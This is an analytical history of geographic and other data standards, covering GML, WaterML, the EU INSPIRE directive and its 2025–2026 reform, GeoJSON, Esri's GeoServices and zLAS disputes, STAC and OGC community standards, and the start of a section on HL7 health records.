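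### Geography Markup Language

The same testbed produced a first draft of Geography Markup Language (GML), which OGC published in 2000. GML is a vocabulary for the data itself, written in XML, a text format that encloses each item in labelled tags. It supplies general parts such as points, curves and times, and each community combines them in its own schema for roads, land parcels or whatever it maps. OGC's Web Feature Service relies on GML to send features, whereas the Web Map Service sends pictures.

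GML soon grew very large. Hartmann (2010), in *Open source vector geoprocessing libraries?*, complained on the GDAL mailing list that version 3.1 ran to 595 pages, almost none of which applied to existing datasets. Rouault (2014), in *GML madness*, showed how this size affected programmers by writing one square in GML 3.2 in many different ways. The shortest version lists the corners in one element, much as Simple Features does. Others give each corner its own element, build the outline from four separate lines, or cut the square into two triangles. There are infinitely many valid ways to write the square, because an element called a composite curve can contain other composite curves, nested to any depth.

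In the debate on INNOQ's *what went wrong with gml* (2007), a participant who had written GML 1.0 defended the design. The first version had in effect included its own schema language, and OGC decided to adopt one from mainstream computing instead. It chose XML Schema, which the participant admitted is complex, though schema authors can keep their own schemas as simple as they like. This is a fair defence for people who write GML, but it does not help people whose programs have to read others' files, because they cannot choose how complicated those files will be, a problem SDTS also had.

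OGC's remedy was also a profile, the *Geography Markup Language (GML) simple features profile (with Corrigendum)*, which limits GML to roughly the shapes that the 1997 specification covers. Safe Software's *OGC GML SF-0*, a page from a converter's manual, explains that full GML also covers topology, changes over time and complex shapes. According to its *GML* page, GDAL has only "limited support" for GML, mainly for files that fit the simple feature model. GML did better than SDTS, partly because this profile, unlike the first SDTS one, described data that databases and desktop programs already handled.

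### WaterML 2.0

GML also served as a foundation for narrower formats. Agencies that measure rivers and groundwater produce *time series*, or lists of timed readings. In the late 2000s an American university consortium had an XML format for these, WaterML, while Australia had the Water Data Transfer Format and Germany had XHydro. A joint working group of OGC and the World Meteorological Organization, the UN weather agency, drew on all three to write WaterML 2.0, which OGC approved in September 2012.

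The group took geometry from GML and the general description of a measurement from another OGC standard, Observations and Measurements, so it could concentrate on what was specific to water data. Some of the same people stayed involved, including David Valentine, who had co-written the American format. The FGDC endorsed the result, but it had endorsed SDTS too, and an endorsement is weaker evidence of adoption than a count of the agencies that send their data this way.

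One of those matters was how to interpret the time between readings. Suppose two agencies each report a river's flow as 12 cubic metres per second at 09:00 and 20 at 10:00. Agency A records the flow at that instant, while agency B records the average over the preceding hour. If agency A's river rose steadily, about 57,600 cubic metres passed its gauge between the two readings. At agency B's gauge, 72,000 cubic metres passed, a quarter more, although the reported numbers and units are identical. WaterML 2.0 has a field for the type of interpolation, so the recipient knows which calculation to use.

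## 2007–2026: a European law that prescribed how environmental map data must be shared

OGC and ISO could publish specifications but could not make governments use them. In 2007 the European Union did so for environmental data with the INSPIRE (Infrastructure for Spatial Information in Europe) Directive. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law. This one requires public authorities to share the map data they already hold if it is relevant to environmental policy, and to publish it in common data models, which are schemas that define each field and its permitted values.

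Pollution and floods cross borders, but in 2007 European countries rarely shared data about them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, found in its *Evaluation of Directive 2007/2/EC establishing an Infrastructure for Spatial Information* (2022) that public authorities' map data had been hard to find, poorly documented, seldom online and often in incompatible formats. It gives the example of the 2010 volcanic eruption in Iceland, when air traffic controllers suddenly needed figures on pollution and visibility from across Europe.

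INSPIRE was much stricter than the American mandate for SDTS, which bound only federal agencies and allowed waivers. INSPIRE covers regional and local authorities too, and it sets a deadline for almost every duty. It doesn't require anyone to collect new data or to make existing data more accurate.

### Themes, duties and deadlines

The law covers 34 themes in three annexes. Annex I of *Directive 2007/2/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) has nine themes that other maps refer to, such as addresses, land parcels, transport networks and protected sites. Annex II covers elevation, land cover, aerial images and geology. The 21 themes of Annex III are more specialised and include species distribution, mineral resources and environmental monitoring stations.

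For each theme, an authority has three layers of duties. The first covers *metadata*, which describes a dataset so that people can find it and judge whether it suits them.

| Layer | What the authority must provide | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | A searchable description of each dataset | 2010 for Annexes I and II, 2013 for Annex III |
| Online services | Ways to find, view and download the data | 2011 for finding and viewing, 2012 for downloading |
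| Common data models | The data itself, in the EU's shared schemas | Annex I: 2012 for new data, 2017 for existing data. Annexes II and III: 2015 and 2020 |

The Commission set out the details in a series of regulations, and technical guidelines explained how to comply. Both relied heavily on ISO and OGC standards. In practice, an authority would describe its data with ISO 19115, display it through a Web Map Service and send it in Geography Markup Language (GML).

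### One agency's air-quality stations

Suppose a national environment agency runs 120 air-quality stations and lists them in a table, one row per station. The table is an existing dataset under Annex III.

The government first has to pass the national law and set up a body to coordinate the authorities involved. The agency then classifies the table under the theme of monitoring stations and writes the metadata, which includes who may use the data, on what conditions, and whether the data conforms to the common model. Someone who knows the table can do both in a day or two.

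The agency then registers the metadata with a national search service, from which the EU's portal collects it. It also puts the stations on a map server and offers them for download. These services have running costs, since the servers must stay up for as long as the data is in use, but one server can handle many datasets.

The last step is to convert the table. The agency writes a mapping from its own columns to the common model for monitoring stations, part of which might look like this:

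| Agency's own table | Common data model |
|---|---|
| Station number 034 | An identifier that is unique across Europe |
| Position in the national grid | A point in a Europe-wide coordinate system |
| "Luft" | Medium monitored: air |
| "laufend" | Measurement regime: continuous |
| "seit 1994" | Period of operation, starting in 1994 |
| Name of the maintenance depot | No counterpart |

Most of the rows need a decision from someone who knows both the stations and the model. For example, the agency might record an instrument that samples one week in four as "laufend" because the programme never stops, but the instrument would be "periodic" in the common model. The agency normally keeps its own table for daily work, so it also has to update the conversion whenever that table changes. The law also allows a *transformation service* that converts the data on request, but that still needs a mapping.

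The agency gains little from this work, because its staff already know what "laufend" means. The gains go to people elsewhere, such as a researcher in the next country who models how smog drifts across the border. With a common model, 27 national conversions replace 702 direct ones between countries. But this saves work only if people use the common version, which the agency cannot control. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 2007/2/EC* (2022) confirms that national governments bear most of the costs, while users notice no extraordinary ones. The largest cost factor was interoperability, the work of making data and services fit together.

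### What the evaluations found

The European Commission has evaluated INSPIRE twice. Its 2016 report on the first evaluation uses the 1,384 datasets that countries had identified in 2007 as its starting point. The evaluation used data from 2013 and 2014, before the deadlines for converting existing data. By then twelve member states had documented at least 80 percent of the datasets they had reported, but many had reported fewer than 150.

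The second evaluation, published in 2022, combined three kinds of evidence. Outside contractors reviewed documents and consulted people in seven member states and four sectors. The Commission held a public consultation for twelve weeks. It also had monitoring data from December 2020 on the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, which gave these averages:

| Measure, December 2020 | Average |
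|---|---|
| Dataset descriptions that met the metadata rules | 59% |
| Datasets that conformed to the common data models | 50% |
| – Annex I themes | 65% |
| – Annex II themes | 52% |
| – Annex III themes | 50% |
| Datasets that people could both view and download | 42% |
| Search, view and download services that met the technical rules | 62–65% |
| Transformation services that met the technical rules | 25% |

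The Annex I datasets had been due for full conversion three years earlier, but only 65 percent had been converted. A larger share of datasets conformed than could be both viewed and downloaded, so some agencies had completed the hardest step and skipped an easier one. The Commission judged the results generally below expectations, with at least twelve countries lagging.

These figures can't show whether countries were improving, because the scoring method changed. Governments assessed themselves until 2018, and in 2019 the Commission began calculating the scores automatically from the metadata countries published. This stricter method lowered the scores. The 50 percent probably still depends partly on what agencies declared, because the metadata includes each agency's own statement of whether a dataset conforms.

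The percentages also gave countries a reason to publish less. There were fewer datasets in 2020 than in earlier years. Some countries had merged local datasets or removed duplicates, but the European Commission suspected that some had also dropped datasets that failed the tests. A country with 100 datasets, half of which conform, can raise its score from 50 to 62.5 percent by deleting 20 of the others instead of converting them.

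There is much less evidence on costs. The Commission reports that direct costs and benefits are still hard to quantify, although member states speak strongly in favour of the benefits. In the countries that did a detailed cost-benefit analysis, results have so far matched the forecasts made before the law. Those countries are probably among the better organised, so their results are weak evidence of the law's value in the rest.

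### Findable data, and who uses it

The best argument for INSPIRE is that public authorities' data became easier to find. In 2007 public administrations shared hardly any map data electronically. By December 2020 the EU's portal had descriptions of 83,805 datasets, about sixty times the number identified in 2007. The count includes many small local datasets, and some of the growth would have happened anyway as governments moved online. But a researcher who wants another country's station data can now search one catalogue instead of contacting ministries, and voluntary cooperation seems unlikely to have produced a catalogue of that size by the same date.

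Pressure from the Commission helped. The Commission sent formal letters to five member states that had failed to connect their search services to the EU portal. Between September 2015 and April 2016 it held 20 meetings with national officials, after which most member states drew up plans to fix their problems. It then asked countries to start with the data they already had to report under environmental law, which had a definite reader. In 2020 only 2,068 datasets, about 2.5 percent of the total, were labeled as environmental reporting data, though some agencies may have left the label off.

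Critics object most to the amount of technical detail in the law. The Commission came to agree, concluding that "technical over-specification" made the law less fit for the future and stopped agencies from using off-the-shelf tools. The rules for online services date from 2009, when maps were usually shared through OGC's older web services. Changing such rules was slow. The Commission gathered evidence on problems with INSPIRE in 2017 and 2018, and four years later it was still planning to adopt the revised regulation on data models.

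GML's complexity was a particular burden, though the regulation on data models never required GML. It required an encoding that followed a general ISO standard, and the guidelines made GML the default. From 2017 the Commission's expert group of national officials also worked on alternative encodings, including GeoJSON, a much simpler text format popular with web developers. The group wrote simplified versions of the models for addresses and monitoring stations for use with GeoJSON.

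This answers only part of the complaint. A web developer can open the GeoJSON file in minutes, but the agency still has to decide whether "laufend" means continuous or periodic. The alternatives also came after the 2017 deadline for converting existing Annex I data, so agencies that had met it had already paid to convert their data to GML.

Critics also called the metadata rules too prescriptive, but these rules are easier to defend. A search engine can't find datasets by theme or country unless their descriptions use the same fields, and writing metadata costs far less per dataset than converting the data.

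It is harder to show that many people outside government use the data. The European Commission says that mostly professionals use the search services, and it describes navigation firms, insurers and property companies using official map data. These examples show that there is a market for such data, but not that firms needed the common models. The evaluation lists the difficulty of telling INSPIRE data from other map data as one of its limitations. Use of the infrastructure was widespread in countries that combined INSPIRE with an active open data policy, and limited in countries that acted only because the law required it. But the countries with the most use may have had better data administration to begin with.

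Common data models are not enough to make data usable either. The Commission's example is EMODnet, a European marine data network, which had to do extra work before users could work with the published datasets. wetransform's *European Spatial Data Infrastructures* also lists patchy availability and uneven quality, even after the final deadline, among the evaluation's findings, as well as substantial costs for harmonising data and running services. The company sells data harmonisation, so it has little reason to overstate the problems with a law that creates its customers, though it does gain from pointing out how hard the work is.

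### The reform of 2025 and 2026

A 2024 amendment reduced how often countries had to report, according to European Sources Online. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing most of the technical obligations, as part of a package to simplify environmental law. *Omnibus VIII* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), explains that the proposal would delete the rules on data models, online services, data sharing and charges. It would also move the datasets to the EU's general open data portal and close the separate INSPIRE portal. The duty to publish metadata would stay.

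The Commission argues that newer laws serve much of the same purpose. The EU's Open Data Directive and a regulation under it require authorities to publish certain "high-value" datasets openly and let software retrieve them directly, and the list includes 33 of INSPIRE's 34 themes. But those laws mainly concern access. The researcher could download every country's station data but would then have to work out what each country's columns meant.

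At a meeting in January 2026, Austria, Belgium, France and Sweden raised questions or comments about the articles on common data models, according to the European Commission's *INSPIRE Proposal* (2026). The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, settled its position on 24 June. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also drops the binding data models but keeps some minimum requirements. Authorities would have to use common coordinate systems, give each object a clear identifier and document the key terms that users need to interpret the data. The metadata would have to name the schema, codes and categories that the dataset uses. The Commission would recommend suitable standards in non-binding guidance.

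Under this version, the air-quality agency would keep its own column for "laufend" and publish a note explaining it. That is much less work for the agency, but each foreign user would have to do the mapping again. The total work could well be greater than before if many people use the data this way, but if hardly anyone does, the Council's version saves a lot of pointless work. The evaluations didn't establish how many such users there are, so it is hard to say which is right.

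The EESC's *GreenData4All*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups, estimates modest savings of about €12 million a year, or roughly €440,000 per member state. The savings may be small partly because many agencies have already paid for their conversions, and changing the law won't recover that money.

The European Parliament's environment committee wanted to keep more of the law. It adopted its report on 10 September 2026 by 58 votes to 9, with 3 abstentions. To keep environmental data comparable across the EU, the report retains simplified provisions on common data models, data sharing and online services. The full Parliament adopted the report in early October, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026). Parliament and the Council were still negotiating on 20 November, according to *Simplification of certain requirements for spatial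 information infrastructure in the Union*, from the automated legislative tracker BILL. The original duties remain in force until both institutions formally adopt a text.

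## 2008–2026: formats that were widely used before they were approved

GeoJSON, which INSPIRE's expert group took up as a simpler alternative to Geography Markup Language (GML), was designed by a few programmers on a mailing list, outside any standards body, and published in 2008. It was already common in web software and databases when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, approved it in 2016. Other map formats have since also been in use before they were approved. Esri, the company behind the shapefile, sought approval for a web interface that its customers had used for years, but withdrew the proposal in 2013.

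### GeoJSON

JSON is a text notation for data that web pages can read directly, and GeoJSON is a set of rules for describing places in it. One of the air-quality stations in the INSPIRE example could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "Feature",
  "geometry": { "type": "Point", "coordinates": [13.4, 52.5] },
  "properties": {
    "station": "034",
    "medium": "Luft",
    "regime": "laufend"
  }
}
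```

The record describes one feature in Berlin, at 13.4 degrees east and 52.5 degrees north. A file with all 120 stations would list 120 such records in a "FeatureCollection". *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler, Daly and colleagues, 2016), the approved text, defines seven types of shape, all from OGC's Simple Features. The producer can put anything under "properties".

Like the shapefile, GeoJSON does not define what a value such as "laufend" means. An agency can therefore publish its data in GeoJSON without asking anyone else how they describe their stations, which was probably much of the format's appeal.

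The idea for GeoJSON came up in late 2006 on the developer chat channels of GDAL and of OpenLayers, a free program for showing maps on web pages. Butler, Daly and colleagues recall in their slides, *GEOJSON*, that an informal group formed in March 2007 and published the specification 375 messages later, in June 2008. That version lists six authors (Butler, Daly and colleagues, 2008), who came from four map software firms and two universities. In *GeoJSON 1.0 Release Announcement*, Schmidt (2008) counted more than 20 applications that already supported the format.

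GeoJSON's authors submitted a draft to the IETF in January 2014. By then many databases and open data platforms used the format. The IETF's *Geographic JSON (geojson)*, the working group's charter, records that implementers "increasingly demand formal standardization". Implementers also wanted a more precise text. The authors chose the IETF because they agreed with its principles and wanted GeoJSON to be alongside its other JSON specifications. They proposed to keep the work as narrow as possible. The working group started from their draft in October 2015 and received approval nine months later. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, called the changes largely formal in its notice, *Protocol Action* (2016).

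The group argued most about coordinate systems. The 2008 version let producers name a file's coordinate system in a field called "crs". But many programs that read GeoJSON have no database of coordinate systems in which to look up the name, and a program that ignores the field will draw the data in the wrong place. The 2016 version dropped the field. All coordinates now use WGS 84, the system behind GPS, with longitude first. The order matters because swapping the two numbers in the example would move the Berlin station to the sea off Yemen.

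The new text also requires the outer edge of an area to run counterclockwise. The unit square in the earlier Simple Features example runs clockwise, so it would break this rule. The 2008 version had not mentioned direction, so Butler and colleagues added that programs should not reject older files because of their direction.

They also ruled out a GeoJSON 2. Anyone who changes the meaning of a field has created a different format and must not call it GeoJSON. This rule prevents a split like the one between versions 1.1.1 and 1.3.0 of the Web Map Service. Even so, the small changes of 2016 left two variants for a while. In *RFC 65*, Gillies proposed updating GDAL so that its users could require the new one.

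Some users had good reasons for wanting other coordinate systems. A land registry that keeps its parcels in a national grid, for example, has to convert every corner before it can publish valid GeoJSON. In April 2026 OGC published *OGC Features and Geometries JSON*, or JSON-FG (Portele and Vretanos, 2026), an extension that allows other coordinate systems again. According to OGC, the additions go mainly into extra fields, so an ordinary GeoJSON program can skip them and still read the rest. The simple version came first and the extension followed for people who needed more, whereas SDTS had started with the general version and left the simple one for later.

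### The GeoServices dispute

In early 2011 Esri asked OGC to approve the GeoServices REST API, the web interface of Esri's server software. Maps, layers and features have web addresses in a fixed hierarchy, and a program that requests one of those addresses usually gets JSON back. The interface covered map images, the data behind them, and processing jobs that run on the server. Oracle and two German organisations, interactive instruments and 52°North, joined Esri in submitting it, according to Geospatial World's *Has OGC Lost its Way?*.

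Esri's customers and partners had worked with the interface for four years, and outside programmers had also implemented it after Esri published the specification in 2010. iTnews' *Open source crusade blocks geospatial standard* put Esri's market share at about 30 percent, with 350,000 customers. Esri argued that JSON and plain web addresses suited the way web developers now worked, and that thousands of them could use a map server at once. OGC's own services were older and relied heavily on XML. The proposal's supporters thought updating them would take a long time because each had its own committee.

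OGC already had standards for the same jobs, however, including the Web Map Service and the Web Feature Service. Opponents estimated that the two sets of services overlapped almost completely in function but could hardly work together. Their objections appear in *Geoservices REST API* (2013), an open letter from OSGeo, a foundation that supports free mapping software. OSGeo's board delivered it to OGC's voting members on 17 May 2013 with 134 signatures.

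The main concern in the letter was government purchasing. Suppose a ministry and a city both require "OGC standards" in their contracts. The ministry buys a server that uses Esri's interface, and the city buys a program that supports only the older services. Both have met the requirement, but the city can't read the ministry's maps. Developers would have to support both sets of services or choose one, and buyers could no longer rely on an OGC label to mean that two products work together.

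Only one supplier, Esri, had a complete implementation. The draft was meant to stay compatible with existing software, so Esri's products would comply almost from the start, while rivals would have to do more work to comply. Critics also pointed out that the specification was already public, so anyone could build software to work with Esri's servers without OGC's approval.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. If approval added nothing useful, it is hard to see why it would do so much harm. The worry makes sense only because the label carries weight with governments, so approval would also have had some value for buyers, who could have held Esri to a text it no longer controlled. Many of the signatories also wrote or sold software built on OGC's existing services, and they stood to lose work if buyers moved to Esri's. That doesn't make them wrong about the duplication. The proposers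 did not deny it, but answered that OGC's rules allowed overlap and that its sensor services already overlapped with the others.

The letter also set out the arguments in favour, including that the draft was "not significantly more broken" than OGC's existing standards. It concluded that simply approving or rejecting the draft would be bad, because approval would make it harder to reconcile the two sets of services and rejection would leave OGC with ageing services and no clear plan to replace them.

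Approval needed only a simple majority, but the vote never finished. The working group asked OGC to withdraw it, and Cameron Shorter, an Australian developer who had campaigned against the proposal, published the text of the motion. Keith Ryden of Esri introduced the motion, Clemens Portele seconded it, and nobody objected. The group's reason was that questions about OGC's procedures, vendor advantage and duplication had "overshadowed technical discussions".

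OGC insisted that the work would go on. In iTnews' *Esri's proposed standard still alive*, Denise McKenzie, an OGC executive, said that Esri had signed over the rights in good faith and that every other member of the group had an equal say in changes. The rules do give members an equal say, but a working group is unlikely to make changes that break software its largest member has already sold. Two years later iTnews called the application a failure and reported that OGC had reformed its procedures to prevent a repeat.

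The GeoServices proposal ran into trouble partly because it had to replace or coexist with several standards whose users were already voting members of OGC. The fact that a dominant company had written the interface does not fully explain the trouble, since OGC had approved KML, the format behind Google's maps of the Earth, in 2008.

OGC eventually modernised its services by developing a new family of interfaces, beginning with one for features. It did this partly through coding sprints, in which programmers meet for a few days to write software against a draft. Most implementations of the features interface return GeoJSON. The 2013 letter had expressed hope for much the same thing, services with simple formats and ordinary web addresses that several groups could build and test.

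### LAS, LAZ and zLAS

Laser scanners on aircraft measure the distance to the ground many times a second and produce a *point cloud*, a huge list of three-dimensional positions. Since 2003 the industry has stored point clouds in LAS, an open format that the American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS) maintains. Many programs used free libraries for reading and writing LAS, so they could exchange files.

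LAS didn't compress the data. Its simplest record takes 20 bytes per point, so a survey of a billion points fills about 20 gigabytes. LAS also stored points in the order the scanner recorded them, so a user who wanted one street had to read the whole file.

Martin Isenburg, a programmer who sold laser-scan software, wrote a compressor called LASzip between 2007 and 2010 and released its code in 2011. Its files have the extension .laz. At best, it cuts a file to about a twentieth of its size, or 1 gigabyte for the billion points, and decompressing the file restores every value. According to OGC, LASzip splits the points into chunks and compresses each one separately. If a chunk holds 50,000 points, a program can read one point by decompressing that chunk rather than all billion points. Newer versions also separate the fields within a chunk, so a program that reads only heights can skip the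 colours.

In January 2014 Esri announced its own format, "Optimized LAS", with the extension .zlas. Esri promised similar savings and faster access, but published neither the source code nor a description of the format, so nobody else could write a program to read it. A year later it released a free Windows library that converted between LAS and zLAS. It then put the library's compiled files on a code-sharing site under an open licence, still without the source code.

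In April 2015, 142 people signed OSGeo's *LIDAR Format Letter*. They asked OGC to make an open standard for laser scans and invited Esri to submit its own format as the basis. They suggested judging a format's openness by whether free libraries could legally implement it. They also asked ASPRS to object to the name "Optimized LAS", because it made a private format sound like an approved version of a public one.

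Esri replied that LAS lacked compression, indexing and stored statistics, and that the open alternatives didn't offer all three. iTnews' *Open source devs in uproar over Esri LAS lock-in plans* reports that the company said it would keep supporting LAS and had not meant zLAS to replace it. The technical complaint was partly fair, since the letter's writers listed the same faults. But LASzip was open and already fixed the largest of them, so Esri could have added an index to it instead of creating a new format.

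LAS and LAZ can coexist without harm because users can convert between them without losing any points. Esri said its library could convert zLAS as well. The dispute was about who controlled the converter, since everyone else would depend on Esri to fix its bugs, support other operating systems and keep it available.

OGC had been trying to bring LAS into its process since at least 2007. Carl Reed, who had worked for OGC, recalled at least two approaches to ASPRS. Rick Pearsall, who was involved, was active in OGC and chaired the ASPRS standards committee, but that did not help. Reed thought a later attempt was making progress until the emails stopped. Nobody seems to have needed OGC's approval badly enough, because the format worked and its owners had little to gain from sharing control.

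OGC has since published LAS 1.4 and LAZ 1.4 as standards. The LAZ announcement is undated but mentions an April 2024 software release, so approval came at least twelve years after the code was released. Isenburg died in 2021. By then, according to OGC, LASzip was the de facto standard for compressing laser scans, and almost every point cloud tool supported it.

### How programmers built STAC

By 2017 satellite agencies and companies were putting large image archives on cloud servers, and each described its images differently. A researcher could find Landsat images with one program and Sentinel-2 images with another, but there was no common way to record where an image file was stored or how much of the image was covered by clouds. The effort to fix this became the SpatioTemporal Asset Catalog, or STAC. Element 84's *STAC* is a history of that effort by an engineer who took part in it.

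Fourteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Planet and DigitalGlobe, met for a sprint in Boulder, Colorado, in October 2017. The non-profit Radiant Earth paid for it, and Chris Holmes, who had publicly doubted Esri's openness in 2013, led it. By the end, the participants had a catalogue of American aerial photographs and a basic server. Five more sprints followed before version 1.0 came out in May 2021.

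An entry in a STAC catalogue is a GeoJSON feature whose shape outlines the ground the image covers, with a few agreed fields that give the time and link to the files. A catalogue can be a set of linked text files with no special server, so a small agency can publish one cheaply. OGC notes that a provider with a large archive can add a search service built on OGC's own interface for features. Two of the sprints were joint meetings with the OGC group writing that interface.

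The group kept the core small and put everything else into extensions. Cloud cover, for example, matters for ordinary photographs but not for radar, so it belongs in an extension. Time was harder to settle because an image can combine several weeks of data, and some participants wanted the core to handle periods as well as moments. The group required one field for a single moment and put start and end times in an extension. So many people used that extension that the group later moved it into the core. Adding to the core only after use had shown what people needed spared others from supporting fields they might never see.

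At the third sprint, members wrote STACLint, a program that checks whether a catalogue follows the STAC rules. STAC's developers could therefore check their work years before version 1.0, whereas SDTS received its mandate before its tests were finished. OGC's interface was still changing in 2020, so the STAC group split the search service from the core to finish the core without waiting.

The US Geological Survey then published a STAC catalogue of its Landsat archive, and Element 84 helped convert the European Sentinel-2 archive. A programmer who learned STAC could now reach two of the largest public image collections. Microsoft invested after this early growth, so its investment can't have been the original cause. OGC approved STAC in October 2025, after the specification had been in use for years.

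### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Element 84, which builds STAC software, later attributed STAC's success to its small core, early tools, public debate, neutral organiser and constant work with users. It calls this approach a playbook and says that GeoJSON followed it earlier and several newer formats have followed it since. All its examples are successes, so they can't show which ingredients mattered, because failed projects may have had them too. Other formats in this field provide a rough check, but there are too few to settle which ingredients mattered.

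These cases do little to support the idea that a neutral organiser is essential. GeoJSON had a mailing list, and LASzip had one programmer with a business to run, yet both spread widely. OGC was willing to act as a neutral host for LAS for years, without success. Radiant Earth was only partly neutral. Planet, a satellite company, supported Holmes's work on STAC, sent people to every sprint and was a main sponsor.

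The free USGS map series had not made SDTS popular, so large public datasets were not enough by themselves either. GeoServices had a large user base and still was not approved, although Esri's customers could keep using the interface without approval.

There is better evidence that a small core helps a format get adopted. GeoJSON, the shapefile, the Web Map Service and STAC were all small, while SDTS and full GML were large and struggled. The cause is still uncertain, because a small format is easier to write for a simple job, and people may agree more easily on simple jobs whatever the format.

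In 2017 STAC also had the advantage of no established common rival, which Element 84's history describes but doesn't count as an advantage. Every provider had its own private scheme, so joining took each of them some work but did not mean that a competitor had won. Esri's proposal in 2013 had to compete with several approved standards and the firms that had built on them. This difference, together with STAC's small core, seems to explain the two outcomes better than the choice of host does.

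A better test would follow a project from the start, before its outcome is known. One candidate is STAPI, a specification for asking a satellite operator to take a new picture. Its developers described it as a community effort on the STAC model in *State of STAPI*, a 2025 FOSS4G conference talk. If it fails despite the sprints and open tools, that would be more informative about this approach than another success.

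### The community-standard route

OGC approved STAC, LAS and LAZ as "community standards", a category for documents written outside OGC. According to OGC's *How our Standards Program Works*, the main condition is very strong evidence that people have implemented the document. A new text by OGC's own members, by contrast, starts as a draft standard and becomes a full standard once it has been implemented.

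OGC's members still review a community standard and vote on it. *Any Objection to Unanimous Consent?* (Parsons, 2026) describes the usual sequence of working group, public review and majority vote. Parsons chairs OGC's board, so the account is sympathetic. Chairs ask the question in the title to check for agreement in meetings, and the 2013 motion to withdraw Esri's proposal passed this way.

OGC does not take over the upkeep of a community standard. *OGC Approves Model for Underground Data Definition and Integration as Official Standard*, a press notice, describes such a standard as a "snapshot" of a mature specification, whose originators share the rights with OGC or license them to it. The STAC developers can therefore keep working as before, while the approved version stays the same until someone submits a newer one. In *Expanding STAC* (2025), Development Seed welcomes this arrangement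 because it gives organisations more confidence without slowing development. The company's favourable view is unsurprising, since it has helped build STAC since 2017, but approval does help government buyers who can cite only recognised standards.

The arrangement also has a drawback, which is that a contract naming the OGC version will require an old one if the outside community moves on quickly. The IETF handled GeoJSON differently. It took charge of the text and forbade changes of meaning under the same name, and the authors marked their 2008 version obsolete. This worked well for a small, stable format, but it would have suited STAC poorly because its users kept asking for new fields.

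The rule about implementation doesn't address the objections of 2013. As OGC summarises it, the rule doesn't require several independent implementations, or the absence of an existing standard that does the same job. Esri's interface had been heavily used for four years, so it might well have met a requirement for strong evidence of implementation. OGC's full procedures set further conditions for community standards, so members may have other ways to refuse one. OGC still uses this route, and in May 2026 it published openEO, an interface for processing satellite data on remote servers, as a community standard (Mohr, 2026, *OGC publishes openEO as a new Community Standard*).

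### A proposal to manage the catalogue

Each standard that OGC accepts from outside describes common things in its own way. STAC and JSON-FG, which OGC published within a year of each other, both add times to GeoJSON features but use different fields for them, so a program that reads both has to support both sets of fields. OGC retires standards that people no longer use, but that doesn't help when both standards are in use.

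After several years of research funded by the European Union, Simonis, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Machine-Interpretable Standards Ecosystem* that many standards define the same basic concepts, such as positions, periods, contact details and the origin of data, in subtly different ways. They propose that authors first write a standard as files that software can read and check, and then generate the document for human readers from those files.

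The main unit is a *building block*, a small reusable piece of a standard. A block for time periods might contain a list of fields, rules for valid values, tested examples and the meaning of each field in a shared vocabulary. Other standards would use the block instead of defining time again. A profile would combine blocks and add stricter rules for one country or trade. *Registers*, or public catalogues, would list the blocks, profiles, checking tools and converters. OGC would run the top-level registers and national agencies would run their own, much as responsibility for web addresses is divided in the internet's domain name system.

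For the air-quality stations, a European profile could require a measurement regime from a fixed list for each station. A German profile might add a required station number, and a city might add the name of the maintenance depot. Data that satisfies the city's profile must also satisfy the German and European ones, so a French program that supports only the European profile can read the regime and skip the depot. The agency can't publish "laufend" in place of "continuous", because that would break the European rule. It would instead register a converter from its own table, which others could find and check.

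The proposal lets others see and reuse the agency's mapping, which should save them some work, but writing it the first time takes at least as much work as under INSPIRE.

Simonis and colleagues also draw on INSPIRE's troubles to suggest that OGC's policies should not prescribe particular software and that no policy should take effect until someone has shown a working way to follow it. They propose eight changes that OGC's members could adopt one at a time, including stable web addresses for each part of a standard, automatic testing of examples, and a declared list of what each standard depends on.

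They also expect AI programs to become major users of map data. A person who sees an elevation of 120 metres with no reference level may know from experience what the producer meant, but a program has to guess. In one OGC trial, AI agents overwhelmed servers with requests because the agents had too little information to make precise ones. Clear definitions would reduce guessing, though the trial doesn't show by how much. A well-described dataset can still contain wrong numbers.

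The paper is a discussion document, and its evidence is mostly worked examples by the scheme's designers. It acknowledges that the tools for generating readable documents still need a lot of investment and that independent registers could diverge. Adoption would be voluntary, whereas INSPIRE had the force of law and only partly succeeded after fifteen years. According to OGC, a meeting in Helsinki in June 2026 was to start putting the scheme into practice in four areas, including digital building permits. Building permits are a demanding case in Germany, which has roughly 11,000 municipalities. A software firm could build once for a national profile and then add small local adjustments, but only if enough municipalities publish their rules in the same register.

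## 2005–2026: health records, sustainability reports and financial incident reports

A mapping agency that sends road data to a neighbouring agency normally wants the neighbour to be able to use it. A hospital that sends a patient's test results to another hospital wants this even more, because a misread result can harm the patient. Both are *exchanging data* about something other than themselves. A company that publishes its carbon emissions, or a bank that tells its regulator about a failed payment system, is *reporting on itself*. A common format lets readers compare an organisation with its competitors, and the one with the worst figures may not want to be compared.

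Health record standards are mostly for exchanging data. Standards for sustainability and financial incident reports cover what organizations report about themselves, and agreement on them has depended much more on regulators.

### Why few hospitals adopted HL7 version 3

Hospitals run separate programs for admissions, laboratories, pharmacies and billing. Since the late 1980s these programs have mostly exchanged messages in a format from Health Level Seven (HL7), a membership organisation that writes standards for health data. In version 2 of the format, a patient's weight could look like this:

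```
OBX|1|NM|29463-7^Body weight^LN||72.5|kg|||||F
```

Each item's position gives its meaning. The third field after the label OBX is the type of measurement, the fifth is the value and the sixth is the unit. Many fields are optional, and a hospital can add its own lines. Two hospitals that wanted to connect therefore had to agree privately on how to fill in the fields, even though both used version 2.

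HL7 tried to end these private agreements with version 3, whose first full edition came out in 2005. According to HL7, version 3 introduced a common Reference Information Model, a shared vocabulary and a formal method for developing messages. Grahame Grieve, an Australian programmer who had worked on it, writes in Health Intersections' *HL7 Progress Report* (2012) that it aimed to make the definitions complete enough that nobody had to consult a local agreement, and to have software generate every message format from the one model.

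The model describes all of health care with a few general classes, such as acts, entities and roles. Weighing a patient is an act of observation, in which an entity (a person) participates in a role (patient). This is precise, and it works equally well for a blood test or a referral. But a programmer who only wants to send "72.5 kg" has to learn the model first, and the resulting XML can easily have twenty levels of nested tags.

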